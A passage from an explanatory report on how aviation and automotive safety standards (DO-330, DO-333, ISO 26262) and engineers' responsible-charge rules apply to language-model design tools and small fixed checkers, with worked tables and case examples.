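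A companion document, DO-330, deals with tools. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it for a stated use. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, developers must qualify any tool that they use to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. How much evidence they need depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. LDRA, another vendor, lists them:

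1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the developer uses its result to justify cutting back some other step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the step that it automates.

The combination gives a tool qualification level, or TQL, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

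| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks source code against a firm's coding rules falls under criterion 3, because it replaces only the manual check against the same rules. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several verification steps in a row, each of which can catch what the others miss. Suppose that a review and a test each miss one error in ten, independently of each other. Together they miss:

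0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If a firm replaces the review with a tool and also drops the test, the tool has to miss no more than one error in a hundred to give the same protection.

For TQL-5, a tool's users mainly have to list what they need from it, confirm that the list is complete and relevant to the credit they claim, and test the tool in the environment where they will use it. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description.

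A tool needs less evidence when someone verifies its output, because the verification can catch the tool's errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies this principle to AI in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA writes that tools may need no qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". A language model's tests of its own code would not be independent, and testing only one function would leave the rest of the code unverified.

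### Credit for formal proofs

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify every assumption and show that they translated the requirements into formal notation correctly. They still have to run some tests on the actual aircraft computer, because a proof about code can't reveal a hardware fault.

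Developers earn this credit one objective at a time. Under the FAA circular, applicants cannot use the supplement on its own, and they should plan which activities will satisfy each objective. A proof that a program never moves a control surface by more than 10° can earn credit for that requirement, but it doesn't show that 10° is the right limit.

These conditions would exclude most of the AI methods described earlier, at least in their current form. In VeriCoT, for example, a language model writes the formula and can supply a false premise, even if Z3's reasoning about that formula is sound. Someone would have to verify the translation and justify the premises before the proof could receive any credit.

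### Tool confidence in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in part 8. A carmaker or supplier gives each use of a tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if there is medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

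| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the firm has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it or assessing how its developers built it. A tool that is often wrong can still be at TCL1 if the process around it reliably catches its mistakes.

In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) classify an AI tool at NVIDIA that reviews the written requirements for in-car software. A language model does the main analysis, while fixed programs fetch the documents and store the results. The tool can't edit a requirement, but it could pass a faulty one, so they rate its impact as TI2. They rate error detection as TD1 because the tool and its workflow have safeguards and later development work should expose errors. They therefore expect the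 tool to be classified as TCL1, provided nobody uses it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

The TD1 rating is open to doubt. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool partly on the grounds that comparing tens of millions of pairs of documents by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. Engineers evidently won't review most of those pairs, so if the tool misses an error in one of them, only later work could catch it. The slides also list complacency as a risk. If engineers began to skip the requirements that the tool had passed, they would remove one of the safeguards that the rating depends on.

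### A language model and a small checker

Suppose a language model writes the code that limits how far a control surface can move, along with a symbolic rationale showing that the movement never exceeds 10°. A small fixed program checks every step of the rationale and confirms that it ends in the formal requirement and applies to the delivered code, not an earlier version. The table applies the aviation rules for level A software to this example, and the car industry's rules to a similar limit on brake pressure.

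| Tool and how the firm uses it | Aviation, level A | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with no check on its output | TQL-1 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| Language model, with full verification of its output | No qualification | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| Fixed checker that replaces one manual check | TQL-5 | TI2, with a TCL that depends on later checks |
| Fixed checker whose result also justifies dropping the only later tests | TQL-4 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

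The second row applies only if the firm verifies everything the standards require of the code. The checker covers the 10° limit, so engineers or other tools would have to verify the rest, such as whether the code responds quickly enough.

A language model would be close to impossible to qualify at TQL-1, because developers must trace the tool's behaviour back to detailed requirements, and nobody can do that for billions of learned numbers. A checker of a few hundred lines is much easier to qualify. Engineers can read it, test it on rationales they know to be wrong, and keep it unchanged when the firm switches to a newer model. It therefore makes sense to qualify the checker instead of the model.

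Experts also have to vet the formal version of the requirement separately, because qualification evidence for the checker alone wouldn't reveal an error in it. If someone enters the limit as 100° instead of 10°, the model can write a valid proof and the checker will correctly accept it. As with Amazon's translated rule documents, the same error would affect every design checked against that rule.

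A tool that writes a checker may also need qualification. FAS explains in guidance on DO-330 that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, tools used to build or verify another tool need qualification if nobody verifies their output. ARCHER's AI agents write checkers for building rules. If a similar system wrote a TQL-4 checker for aircraft software, the firm would have to verify the checker's code or qualify the AI that wrote it.

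A fixed program also has to check enough. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) had language models compare two editions of a car industry standard, each more than 100 pages long. For each section of the new edition, the models had to find the relevant sections of the old one. The combined answers of three models included 79% of the relevant sections. A simple program then compared the wording and removed poor matches, and 87% of the remaining matches were correct.

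The filter can remove a wrong section but can't restore one that all three models missed. It tests whether related sections use similar words, a necessary condition that an answer can meet and still be wrong or incomplete. Cheng and colleagues stress that their checks don't eliminate errors. A valid proof, by contrast, is sufficient to establish the property it proves. Only a sufficient check, or a set of checks that together cover the requirement, can justify leaving the language model unqualified.

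If the checker is another language model, it would also need qualification unless someone verified its verdicts, because it automates a verification step and could miss an error. Even at TQL-5, the firm would have to show that the model did what its users needed, which would be difficult given how many misstated rules the LLM judges missed in EngTrace. The firm would also have to show that the model was deterministic. Fixed settings can make a model repeat its answer to the same input, but it may still give a different verdict when the rationale is worded slightly differently.

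Di Miscio and Saracino plan to have AI reviewers catch errors made by AI that writes requirements, with people supervising both. Introducing the reviewers first is sensible, because the firm can measure how often they miss errors in human work. But the firm would need to repeat the classification once AI writes the requirements, since a reviewer may share blind spots with an AI writer that it doesn't share with human authors.

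### European aviation rules on AI

EASA's rules for AI in aviation were still at the proposal stage in autumn 2026. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, also unpublished at that date, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

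In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest guidance on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, which includes systems that reason with explicit rules, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA expects users, organizations and authorities to have the information they need to understand an AI system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with the amount of explanation suited to the situation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA says in the same article that its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's role can be, and doesn't let safety-related systems keep learning in service.

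These rules mostly concern AI used in operations, where an explanation has a different purpose from a design rationale. A pilot may have seconds to act on an AI system's advice and can't verify it first, so the explanation has to help the pilot judge when to trust the system. An engineer usually has time to check the design itself, and after a complete check doesn't need to know how the model works.

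Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes design tools as a separate part of EASA's programme for 2024 to 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft ISO standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and a joint European and American aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, which was due for publication at the end of 2026. Until such documents take effect, developers who use a language model on aircraft software have to work with DO-330's existing criteria.

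### Responsible charge

In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed engineer to sign and seal designs that affect public safety. The engineer must have been in responsible charge of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this as active involvement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. By NSPE's definition, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings is not in responsible charge.

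NSPE's ethics board applied this to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer had used AI drafting software to prepare plans and given them only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions were wrong and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, but it did not object to the software itself. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in the same year that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace an engineer's professional judgment.

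Gass, in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, describes a designer who stayed closely involved. The task was to design the wiring for two outdoor heat-pump units at a house, under the US National Electrical Code. The label on the larger unit required wires that could carry at least 22 A and a breaker of no more than 30 A. The table shows how the design changed. (In American wire gauge, or AWG, a lower number means a thicker wire.)

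| | AI's first suggestion | After the designer's questions | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker, smaller unit | 20 A | 25 A | 25 A |
| Breaker, larger unit | 25 A | 30 A | 30 A |
| Wire, both units | 12 AWG | 10 AWG | 10 AWG |
| Type of wiring | Indoor cable | Wires rated for wet locations | Wires rated for wet locations |

The AI had assumed a typical indoor circuit. In some answers it also suggested single-pole breakers, although a 240-volt circuit of this kind needs a two-pole breaker that disconnects both live wires. The designer supplied the missing facts one at a time, asked the AI to justify its answers against the code, and checked the final design against the code and the manufacturer's labels.

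The designer's own reasons need some checking too. The study justifies the 10 AWG wire by adding 25% to the minimum on the label:

22 × 1.25 = 27.5 A

But manufacturers normally include this allowance for the compressor when they calculate the minimum, so the designer seems to have counted it twice. According to the text, 12 AWG would have been enough for the smaller unit, and the designer chose 10 AWG to keep the two circuits consistent and easier to inspect. That is a good reason, but the study's summary table lists the 25% rule instead. The AI's first breaker for the smaller unit is also 30 A in the text but a different size in the table. The thicker wire is safe, but an electrician who relied on the recorded reason could apply the wrong rule to the next job.

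A short program could compare the breaker and wire ratings with the labels. The designer contributed more by recognizing that the units stood outdoors and ran on 240 volts, and by asking what followed from that. Gass presents a single teaching case, with a reconstructed dialogue and an unnamed AI tool, so the case illustrates a way of working but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

### Signing a design after a check the engineer can't follow

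Unlike the heat-pump designer, who could follow every calculation, an engineer can't follow a solver's proof with a million steps. It is debatable whether that engineer may sign the design.

One argument for letting engineers sign a design without following every step of its formal proof is that they already sign designs that depend on structural analysis software, which may solve hundreds of thousands of equations at once. They check the inputs, compare the result with a rough estimate, and make sure the method suits the structure, but they don't repeat the arithmetic. A formal proof is in some ways easier to trust, because a second program by different developers can recheck it. If the law required engineers to follow every step, they might have to use simpler, less accurate methods or pretend to have read the proof.

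The case against signing is that responsible charge requires control over the decisions, and a check at the end doesn't provide it. An engineer who can't follow the check may also fail to notice that it tests the wrong thing. The public takes a signature to mean that a person with relevant knowledge takes responsibility for the design and can explain it after an accident. If the engineer can only report that the program returned "Valid", the signature adds little to the program's result. EASA similarly warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough in aviation, and critics of AI in nuclear licensing worry about the same kind of nominal review.

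Much of this disagreement is about what the engineer needs to understand. It seems reasonable to sign a design without following the proof, as long as the engineer understands what it proves and from which assumptions. Even with a perfect proof, the engineer shouldn't sign the design for the 6 m beam without knowing whether the rules included the buckling clause and whether the slab really restrains the top flange. The engineer doesn't need to know how the solver searched for a contradiction.

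An engineer who first saw the design when it was finished wouldn't meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge, even if they understood the result. To use AI and stay in responsible charge, the engineer would have to set the requirements, choose between the main alternatives, and decide which clauses apply, all while the design could still change. The machine check could then replace much of the arithmetic in the final review.

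The engineer also needs evidence that the checker can be trusted, and few structural engineers could examine a solver's code. In aviation, the developer gathers this evidence and the authority can ask to see it. A building authority could adopt a similar arrangement because DO-330, as Pothon explains, lets other industries define their own criteria and then use its five levels. The authority could, for example, require stricter evidence for a checker that replaces an independent engineer's review than for one that only repeats it.
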